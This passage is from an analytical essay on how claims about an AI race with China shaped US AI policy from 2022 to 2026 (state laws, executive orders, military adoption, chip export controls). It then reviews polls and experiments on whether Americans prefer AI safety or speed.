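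Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Newsom (2024) gave the state senate his reasons in writing, and China was not among them. He objected that a law covering only the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it would impose strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model. He also worried about holding back innovation, and pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. The state's Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, thanked him and said the bill had put California's place as "the global hub of innovation" at risk (CalChamber, 2024). These worries about competition need not concern China, since a governor has as much reason to fear losing companies to Texas.

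The developers who opposed the bill avoided the expense of testing and the legal risk of doing it badly. The people who lost protection are harder to name, because they are whoever a dangerous model might one day have hurt. Companies disagreed about the bill. Elon Musk supported it, although his own AI company would have had to comply. A year later, when China was no less of a rival, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

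President Biden's 2023 order contained a more modest safeguard, which required the largest developers to report on their training and test results. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks then argued that R1 proved Trump right, because Biden had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But R1 cannot have prompted the repeal, because the Republican platform had promised it in July 2024, six months before the model appeared. Three days after the repeal, Trump ordered agencies to drop other policies that were "barriers to American AI innovation", according to the text of the order reproduced by CounselStack.

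Sacks did not say how much time or money anyone had spent complying with the reporting rule. The amount was probably small, because a developer that tests its models anyway only has to send the results to one more office. When the rule ended, the government lost its right to know what the tests found. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how it recovered some of that knowledge through agreements between the Commerce Department and leading developers to test models before release. These agreements are voluntary, so a company can leave whenever it likes.

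### The attempts to block state laws

With little federal regulation, state legislators wrote their own AI rules, and parts of the industry asked Washington to override them with federal law, which is called preemption. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI rules into their budget bill. Arbel and Tokson collected some of the arguments for the ban. The head of a technology trade group called it "important in the race against China", a lobbyist warned that a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow the country down, and advertisements urged people not to let China "get the upper hand".

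The lobbyist had a point about the burden of differing state rules. If a small developer needed two weeks of legal work for each state, complying in all fifty would take one lawyer nearly two years, while complying with a single national standard would take two weeks. But this is a reason to adopt a national standard, which the House was not offering.

On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Republican governors had objected to losing their own laws, and Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. Many of the senators who voted to remove it also say that America must beat China, so they evidently didn't think that beating China required the ban.

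Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order that set up a team in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money. At the signing he called AI a strategic priority and said the companies needed a central source of approval, according to Hendrix (2025), in *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order*. A president can't repeal a state law by order, and Olivier Sylvain, a law professor whom Hendrix interviewed, had predicted that the order would fail in court. The same month, New York's governor signed a law on the most advanced models. The order's threats still helped developers, because a state legislator who wanted a new AI law now had to allow for the cost of a federal lawsuit and the loss of the broadband money.

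By May 2026 the White House was making exceptions. Semafor reported that OpenAI was pushing for state regulation with the White House's permission. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president was one of the main donors to an election committee that wants federal law to override the states. OpenAI may have concluded that if states were going to regulate anyway, it was better to help write the rules. It is harder to explain why the White House would allow this if state rules endanger America's lead.

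### Hegseth and "imperfect alignment"

Pete Hegseth applied the race argument to weapons and did not need to persuade a legislature. In January 2026 he issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes them as an agenda for adopting AI at "wartime speed". In the strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth cited Trump's policy of global AI dominance and predicted that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins" (quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*). He told commanders that acting too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

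The safeguards at stake were the time the armed forces spend checking a system before relying on it and the internal rules requiring those checks. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, Hegseth gave a board the power to waive requirements that Congress has not written into law. A critic in Inkstick, a security policy magazine, objected that the Pentagon would now judge success by how fast it adopts a technology rather than whether the technology works reliably.

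Hegseth's argument is partly sensible, because an army that waits for a flawless system will never have one, and soldiers can die for lack of a useful tool as well as from a faulty one. But all current AI systems are imperfectly aligned, so his sentence, taken literally, allows any degree of imperfection. A commander needs to know how imperfect a system is. Suppose it picks out 500 targets a week. If one in 1,000 is a civilian vehicle mistaken for a military one, the commander should expect a mistake about every two weeks. If one in 20 is, the commander should expect 25 mistakes a week. Hegseth compared the gain from speed with the loss from an accident, as the share model does, but gave no number for either.

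He also wrote that the armed forces must build on their "lead over our adversaries" in adopting AI. A force that is ahead has more time to check its systems than one that is behind. A hasty choice would mainly harm soldiers and the civilians near them, while AI suppliers gain orders and face fewer of the reviews that delay payment.

Hegseth may have wanted these changes regardless of China. Two months earlier he had announced an overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons, also for the sake of speed. But the race argument was part of his reasoning for these changes, whereas Sacks added it afterward with R1.

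### The order Trump postponed for twelve days

Early in 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software, including the systems of banks and hospitals. Administration officials responded by drafting an order on AI and cybersecurity. Under the draft, which the law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein read in a leaked copy, developers could give the government a powerful new model for up to 90 days before release, so that defenders could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had it. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models qualified. Participation was voluntary, and the drafters wrote that nothing in the section authorized mandatory licensing.

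Trump planned to sign an AI executive order on May 21 alongside technology executives. About three hours before the ceremony, when some of them were already in the air, the White House called it off. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, and he said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) quotes more of his remarks, including that AI was bringing in "tremendous numbers of jobs" and that the order could have been a "blocker".

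Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had called that morning. According to press reports summarized in Pigman's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026), he warned that the order would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China, and he feared that a voluntary review could later become compulsory. The Washington Post reported that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called. Musk denied it, and Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterward.

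Other explanations circulated too. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". People in the industry questioned why the Treasury would lead part of the work instead of the agencies that usually handle software security. Some of Nextgov's sources said that several chief executives could not attend. Trump's dislike of regulation and a caller's warnings about China may both have contributed, and the public record doesn't show how much each mattered.

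The objection that the scheme would cause delay had some force, even though the scheme was voluntary. If the best Chinese models are about six months behind, 90 days is half the lead. A developer that took part would also release its models later than one that didn't. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, noted that companies had recently released six models in three months, a pace that could overwhelm the government's testers. But the 90 days would have delayed only the release. The developer could have kept using the model itself and working on the next one, so the delay would have hurt its sales and customer numbers much more than its research.

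Frazier and Rozenshtein accept the drawback but argue that if the order were scrapped, officials would still intervene in AI, case by case and without settled rules, and would overreact after the first serious attack.

On June 2, twelve days after the postponement, Trump signed a nearly identical order. Lennett (2026) compared the two texts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* and found that the 90 days had become 30. According to Pigman's summary of earlier reports, companies had already been asking for 14, so 30 may be an ordinary compromise. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, thought it gave security agencies too much influence.

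Developers who wanted to ship quickly gained 60 days, while operators mentioned in the signed order, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, will have less time to repair their systems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had supported voluntary vetting. Both already submitted models for testing, so the scheme would have required little more of them and put some pressure on competitors to do the same. The race argument therefore helped some AI companies against others.

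### Chip exports: one goal and two opposite policies

People have used the goal of winning the AI race to justify both banning the sale of advanced chips to China and repealing that ban, so the dispute is the clearest test of how much that goal determines policy.

The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Some of its officials later came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to get it would have a lasting advantage. China could not make the best chips itself, so they reasoned that denying it those chips would keep it from getting AGI first. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued for tighter limits on similar grounds.

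Nvidia called the chip export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Sacks argued that Chinese AI running on American chips is better for the United States than a ban that pushes China to build its own. Several people in the Trump White House also doubted that AGI was close, including Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser, who called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Holding a rival back by a year or two is worth much less if AGI is further away than that.

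The two camps disagree about how far Chinese chipmakers can replace the chips Americans refuse to sell, which the slogan leaves out. If Chinese companies wanted $20 billion worth of American chips and Washington blocked the sale, for example, the camps would disagree about how much of that demand Chinese chipmakers could meet.

| Share that Chinese chipmakers can replace | Computing power China goes without | Extra sales for Chinese chipmakers |
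|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $18 billion worth | $2 billion |
| 80 percent | $4 billion worth | $16 billion |

In the first case the ban works well. In the second it barely slows Chinese developers and gives Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, revenue for research. Scott Bessent guesses that Chinese chipmakers are many years behind, which would put the situation closer to the first case. But domestic chips had won about two-fifths of the Chinese market by 2025, which suggests the second case, although those chips are slower. Their share also rises with time, so someone who expects AGI in two years and someone who expects a competition lasting decades can accept the same figures and recommend opposite policies.

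DeepSeek's success did not resolve the dispute over chip export controls. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), an essay critical of both Washington and the technology industry, argues that the controls failed whether DeepSeek did without the best American chips or obtained them illegally. But the ban could have let some chips through and still hindered the company. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

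Nvidia and Anthropic both had something to gain from the sides they took. Nvidia wanted the sales, and it also benefits when programmers everywhere write software for its chips. Anthropic needs enormous computing power, so a ban on sales to Chinese buyers reduces competition for a limited supply of chips as well as holding back its Chinese competitors. Either company could still be right about the national interest, but their own interests explain their positions better than their shared wish for an American victory does.

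The policy has changed direction repeatedly since Trump returned to office:

- **April 2025.** The Commerce Department blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within Biden's limits.
- **July 2025.** The administration reversed itself after personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term protested to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that this endangered America's military and economic edge.
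- **December 2025.** Trump allowed sales of the stronger H200, with the government to take a quarter of the revenue. He signed the order against state AI laws the same week.
- **November 2026.** The Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips in data centers outside China.

China's government also affected the outcome. Lutnick had said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Phenomenal World reports that the remark angered officials in a country where the opium trade is still remembered, and that they told developers not to buy the H20. China has since ordered few H200s. The July reversal therefore brought Nvidia much less than Huang had hoped and did little to make China dependent. The 2022 controls had already given Chinese chipmakers a reason to expand.

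Officials in the bureau that oversees export controls have tried both to speed up chip sales and to restrict them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. On November 16, 2026, his bureau issued a 132-page rule meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips in other countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) explains that exporters now need licenses to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and that data centers must check who owns or controls their customers. The bureau skipped the usual public comment period, which agencies often do only in emergencies.

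The rule came out days after Huang resigned from Nvidia following reports of affairs, including one with a business associate whose company, Megaspeed, had reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. Officials had been concerned about China for years, so that concern does not explain the timing. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule "long-awaited" and saw it as a sign that the affair was influencing policy. House Democrats were also asking for records of how officials had handled an investigation into diverted chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Nvidia lost in November what it had spent years trying to protect, and data center operators in the five countries now bear part of the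 burden of the rivalry, though they had no part in it.

### The government against the companies, and the companies against speed

The government's actions against the leading American developers in 2026 show that talk of China is not simply a way for companies to get what they want. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of models, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers regained access on July 1. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an October analysis in Lawfare, concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

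Sacks had feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory, while Frazier and Rozenshtein had feared improvised intervention without a scheme. The June withdrawal partly bore out both fears, and an American company lost nearly three weeks of sales of its best products. The withdrawal makes no sense if winning means having the world run on American technology, but it could make sense if winning means keeping the strongest models away from adversaries. The episode is evidence against capture by the whole industry, but it doesn't rule out favoritism within it, because an official with this power could also use it to favor one American company over another.

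In September Amodei said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Musk and Altman, who also head leading AI companies, publicly agreed. On a visit to Ireland the next day, Trump blamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found that Trump and his allies dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving. The administration's draft order to create a self-regulating body for the most advanced developers had already stalled, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary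 accord among six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

A president was now using the AI race as an argument, against the wishes of some of the people who had made the same argument to Congress. But a company risks little by asking for a common slowdown while the government refuses one, so the requests are weak evidence of what the companies would have given up.

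Suspicion of self-interest led to a lawsuit within days. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Competition gives subscribers a better model every few months for much the same fee, and four companies that agreed to release improvements more slowly could save money at their customers' expense. A good motive may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, although the association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. But public statements of support are not an agreement, and the subscribers would have to prove that one exists.

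Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for its November publication *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. As in Gan's model, a company that slows down alone gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring, but a common rule among competitors can raise antitrust concerns.

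On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Brockman had funded candidates that year who opposed strict regulation. The proposal is compatible with that funding, since a pact among laboratories would not involve legislators.

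Their suggested yardstick was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that companies could easily game it, that it misses much of what makes models capable, and that it would push laboratories toward reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. The choice of yardstick affects who has to slow down, because a company that gets most of its progress from predicting text would reach the limit sooner than one that relies on reinforcement learning. Each therefore has a stake in the technical argument and its outcome. Neither proposal binds Chinese developers, and Trump's objection to slowing down applies to any pact that leaves them out.

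### How often the argument changed the outcome

The table gives a judgment on ten of these decisions. "Probably" means the argument came before the decision, reached the person who made it, and appeared in the reasoning.

| Decision | Use of the race argument | Did it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip restrictions, 2022 | To deny China chips | Probably |
| SB 1047 veto, 2024 | Against safety tests | No sign of it in Newsom's reasons |
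| Repeal of Biden's order, January 2025 | Against reporting rules | No, since Republicans had promised the repeal earlier |
| Ten-year ban on state laws, 2025 | For the ban | No, since the Senate removed it |
| H20 sales, July 2025 | To sell China chips | Probably, along with lobbying and trade talks |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | For the order | Possibly |
| Hegseth's AI strategy, January 2026 | For faster adoption | Possibly |
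| Postponed safety order, May 2026 | Against early access | Probably, but for twelve days and perhaps a shorter window |
| Refusal to slow down, September 2026 | Against a slowdown | Possibly |
| Rule on overseas data centers, November 2026 | To deny China chips | Possibly, but a scandal affected the timing |

Three of the ten decisions are rated "probably", and two of those are opposite choices about chips. Three in ten is not a general rate, because all ten became known partly through arguments about China. Someone else could reasonably rate a "possibly" decision higher or lower, particularly the refusal to slow down. Trump gave the race as his reason for refusing, but he has opposed regulation on many subjects unrelated to China.

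In these few cases, the argument worked best on people who could decide alone. Huang and Sacks each had to persuade only the president, while the lobbyists for the ban on state laws needed a majority of the Senate, whose members had constituents with other concerns, and got only one vote.

The argument may also affect choices that nobody can count because they leave no vote or veto message. A legislator may never introduce a bill because she expects opponents to accuse her of helping China, and an official may ask for 30 days of testing because a request for 90 has already failed.

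## What the public wants, according to polls and experiments

An accusation of helping China will deter a legislator only if she thinks her voters would hold it against her. People who make race claims speak for those voters, but pollsters have been asking voters directly since at least 2018. Most Americans say it matters at least somewhat that their country leads in AI, and most also say AI is developing too fast. When pollsters make them choose, they usually prefer caution to speed, but the margin depends heavily on how the question describes each option.

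### How much Americans value leading

In June 2026, 43 percent of American adults said it was extremely or very important for the United States "to be the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence", according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). The center, which takes no policy positions, surveyed 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28. In its *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 22 percent chose "extremely important", 21 percent "very", 34 percent "somewhat", 13 percent "not too" and 9 percent "not at all".

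*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) reports a survey of 2,000 members of RAND's American Life Panel in the spring of 2025, which RAND funded from its own income and philanthropic gifts. Respondents rated the importance of American leadership in developing and using AI from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). The majority in the title is the 72 percent who gave a 6 or higher, including 37 percent who gave a 10.

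Most of the gap between 43 and 72 percent comes from which answers each organization counted. The 72 percent includes answers of 6 out of 10, which sounds more like "somewhat important" than "crucial", and adding Pew's "somewhat" answers brings its total to 77 percent. Counting only the strongest answer gives 22 percent for Pew's "extremely" and 37 percent for a 10 in the other survey. The remaining difference could come from the year, the panel, or people choosing a 10 more readily than the word "extremely".

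RAND concluded that the public appears to agree that winning the race should be a top national priority. Its question can't support that conclusion because respondents rated leadership by itself, without comparing it to other goals. The same person could also have given a 10 to both clean water and good schools.

AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, and asked how important six goals should be in the government's approach to AI (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About 8 in 10 called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Most gave the same rating to limiting environmental harm and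 to economic growth, and about half gave it to promoting innovation. Competing with China came last, at slightly under half, close to Pew's 43 percent.

RAND also examined whether rivalry with China explains the wish to lead. Respondents rated their worry about China taking first place on the same scale. Thirty-eight percent gave a 10 and 72 percent gave at least a 6, almost exactly the figures for American leadership. But after RAND allowed for sex, education and age, people who said they were more familiar with AI applications rated American leadership higher, while worry about China hardly varied with familiarity. RAND infers that many Americans want the opportunities AI offers, and that their worry about a Chinese lead comes from how they see China in general.

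That reading is reasonable but indirect. Familiarity can explain why some people rate leadership higher than others do without explaining why the average is high. Someone who knows nothing about AI and gives a 9 because China is a rival would fit the data just as well. RAND would have learned more by asking people for their reasons.

Americans also disagree about whether there is a lead to defend. In Pew's June survey, 36 percent said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent said the United States was, 18 percent called the two about equal and 33 percent weren't sure. The same month, *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp 2026) reported a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in which just over half of Americans saw their own country as the dominant AI superpower. (The pollster, the British firm Public First, is unconnected to the Anthropic-backed Public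 First Action.) Pew's "equal" and "not sure" options don't explain the difference, since three in four respondents who named a country named China. Perhaps "dominant superpower" makes people think of money and power, while "more advanced" makes them think of technology.

Disagreement about which country is ahead affects every poll question that mentions losing the lead. The best American models are some months ahead, but a respondent who thinks China has already overtaken the United States would see no loss in accepting rules that might "cede" first place. Another who thinks the same might want to speed up to regain it.

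### Choosing between safety and speed

Polls on the pace of AI have produced unusually similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent held that view in February 2026, while 2 percent said too slowly, 19 percent said about right and 16 percent were unsure. YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent said too quickly in May. AP-NORC found 64 percent in September, after Trump had refused calls for a slowdown, with 8 percent saying too slowly.

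These questions don't mention a rival or ask who should slow down. A person can think AI is developing too fast and still oppose slowing down unless China does too. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, rejected the argument that "they're doing it, so we have to do it", but others who said "too fast" may accept it.

Several pollsters have asked people to choose between caution and speed in AI development. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, taken from December 12 to 15, 2025, 8 in 10 chose a careful approach that manages potential risks to the United States, and 2 in 10 chose rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

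Change Research, a polling firm that works mostly for Democrats and progressive groups, surveyed 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026. Most wanted stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were less supportive, but more of them favored regulation than opposed it. In the firm's March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, a majority wanted stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive, and a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, so many voters evidently wanted both.

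In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63 percent said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026).

The split need not be reckless, even alongside the 63 percent. A "real possibility" could mean one chance in two or one in a thousand. Voters who believe that China will build dangerous AI whatever Americans do may also think that slowing down alone would barely reduce the risk. Politico would have had to ask how likely respondents thought the danger was, and how much they thought slowing down alone would reduce it, to know whether they were accepting a large danger for the sake of winning.

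*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), published by Semafor in March, describes a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations whose members include actors, musicians and writers. Rules for AI and copyright protection were both more popular than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. The evidence is weak, because the article gives neither the sample size nor the wording, and the popularity of separate statements doesn't show which trade-offs people would accept. The sponsor also has an interest in the result, because OpenAI had told the White House that America would lose the AI race if AI companies lost access to copyrighted works, and the campaign represents people who want payment for those works.

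### What the wording changes

The clearest effect of wording appeared within a single week. On September 15 and 16, 2026, while Politico was publishing its split result, a pollster asked 1,007 likely voters, "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Seventy-six percent chose safety and 12 percent chose innovation, according to *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page results sheet that doesn't name its sponsor. The question didn't mention China or any drawback of prioritizing safety.

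The table lists it with the other forced choices and includes a June 2024 poll of 1,040 people that the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious approach, shared with TIME.

| Reported by | Date | Option set against caution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI* | September 2026 | Innovation | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
| Balara | December 2025 | Rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
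| TIME | June 2024 | Going as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% careful in each party |
| Swartz | April 2026 | Keeping the lead, which stricter rules might give to China | Majority for stricter rules |
| Goddard | September 2026 | Not slowing down, and so not risking falling behind | Split |

Mentioning China isn't enough to overturn the preference for caution, since Fox's poll mentioned it and got one of the most lopsided results in its favor. Caution does worst when the question attaches a loss to it. Fox's respondents chose between two attractive descriptions, while Politico's had to accept slowing down and possibly falling behind in exchange for safety. Change Research's question also included a drawback, but a majority still chose caution, perhaps because "stricter rules" sounds like it would affect companies and "slow down" sounds like it would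 affect the country. Nobody has tested that explanation.

The poll answers conflict less if people can hold two goals at once. In AP-NORC's survey, about 8 in 10 people rated human control as highly important and slightly under half rated competing with China that way, so at least a quarter must have rated both highly important. These people would count as supporters of the race in one poll and might count as opponents in another that made them choose, even though their views had not changed.

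The AI Policy Institute ran the most thorough test of wording in a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports support for federal oversight in eight versions, from 59 percent for national security testing of the most capable models to 78 percent for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. It also set three policies against one another in pairs:

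- Mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78 percent to 8.
- Mandatory standards beat a ban on more powerful AI by 66 percent to 21.
- A ban beat no regulation by 63 percent to 17.

Unlike the preferences of the electrician, the safety officer and the farmer, these majorities don't form a cycle, so mandatory standards win whatever the order of voting. But the list left out the options in the race argument, such as going faster to beat China or slowing down together with it, so we can't tell where those would rank. And a ban wasn't the first choice of all the 63 percent who chose it, since most of the sample preferred standards when they were an option.

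Hearing opposing arguments doesn't seem to change many minds about testing AI. From July 30 to August 7, 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults a briefing and ten arguments, five for and five against requiring tests of AI programs that make important decisions about people. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that 60 percent found it convincing that such caution would hurt innovation, and 83 percent found it convincing that government should prevent harm in advance, so at least 43 percent found both convincing. In the end, 79 percent favored the tests, including 84 percent of Republicans. But the five opposing arguments didn't include the one politicians use most, which is about China.

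Sponsors can influence a poll's result through the options they offer. In the institute's 2024 poll, the careful option included keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter who feared China had a reason to pick it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against superintelligence, found only 5 percent support for "fast, unregulated development" among 2,000 adults in fall 2025. Few people would choose a policy described as "unregulated", and four times that share chose speed when Fox's poll included a reason for it. Still, sponsorship doesn't explain the general preference for caution. Fox hired one Democratic and one Republican firm to run its poll, and 8 in 10 respondents chose the careful approach.

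### The votes on data centers

Unlike a poll, a ballot measure takes effect. Of the 41 local data center measures that CNBC counted on November 3, 2026, the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota.

The results don't show that these voters want America to lose. A town bears the noise, the strain on its water supply and perhaps higher bills, while more than 330 million people share any national advantage from the data center. In the share model, the town's bias ratio is far below 1, so it can reasonably refuse a project that would benefit the country. The 41 places were also not typical, because people rarely put a question on the ballot where nobody is angry about it.

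A Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* found 37 percent in favor of a new data center in their area and 28 percent opposed. Support fell to 23 percent if the center would add $5 a month to respondents' energy bills, and to 12 percent if it would add $50. A company that paid the whole cost of its power might therefore win over some opponents.

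Some voters who oppose local data centers would accept them if AI were regulated. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning local data centers and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, and 57 percent chose the ban. Only 38 percent chose the ban when the other option required the data center's AI systems to meet safety, security and transparency standards and included protections for workers, while 47 percent chose the data center. Those standards wouldn't make the building quieter or its electricity cheaper, so part of the opposition to data centers must be opposition to how companies develop AI. A data center is one of the few parts of the industry that a town can vote on.

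### Experiments on race messages

Researchers can test whether claims about an AI race change minds by randomly assigning people to read different messages. Polls can't show this, because people who already favor a race may be the ones who notice the claims. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran such an experiment in 2018 with 2,000 American adults. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their 2019 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the design.

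Everyone first read that leading analysts believed "an AI arms race is beginning", with the United States and China spending billions on uses such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. One group read nothing else, and the other three each read a short news article with a different message:

- **Nationalist.** The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
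- **Danger of the race.** The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- **Common humanity.** The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that worsened the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

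On average, people weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation, and their answers on one were almost unrelated to their answers on the other (a correlation of −0.05). The nationalist article and the common-humanity article had little effect on these answers. The article about the danger of the race, which quoted Musk, reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, and its readers were more likely to see investment and cooperation as alternatives. Zhang and Dafoe conclude that a warning about an arms race needs to explain the trade-off between the two.

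The effect is probably smaller than 27 percent sounds. If answers ran from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement and averaged 0.6, a 27 percent drop would bring the average to about 0.44, which is still weak agreement. Both warnings mentioned the same risk of war, so the difference between them may have come from Musk's fame, the exact words or chance.

A more serious limitation for judging race claims is that every respondent, including those who read no article, had first read that a race was beginning. The nationalist article may have had little effect because this opening had already influenced respondents. Testing the effect of describing AI as a race would require a group that read about AI with no mention of a rival, and such experiments are hard to find.

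The nearest substitute is a before-and-after comparison by America's New Majority Project, a Republican-leaning polling effort linked to former House Speaker Newt Gingrich. At first, 66 percent of respondents preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19 percent preferred policies that allow it. After the pollsters asked them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, 50 percent preferred limits and 33 percent wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible.

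The 14-point shift toward speed is large, but everyone heard the warning, so the result doesn't show how many people would have changed their answers just from being asked again. The shift may also understate the effect, because people like to seem consistent. The project tells readers that the threat from China "can soften support for restrictions on AI development", which is advice for people who want fewer restrictions. It also reports that rapid development remains a minority position.

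The same survey helps explain why voters who want limits may hesitate over a treaty. Seventy-four percent didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI, including 66 percent of Democrats. Politicians who say that no agreement with Beijing is possible are drawing on a distrust that most of the public already shares.

### Preferences in China and six other countries

In December 2025, researchers put the same choices to people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report on 14,239 respondents, at least 2,000 in each country. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two packages whose features the researchers vary at random. Each package was a proposal for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, with three features:

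- It aimed either to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or to strengthen "technological innovation in AI".
- Either governments or technology firms would develop it.
- It would apply either nationally or internationally.

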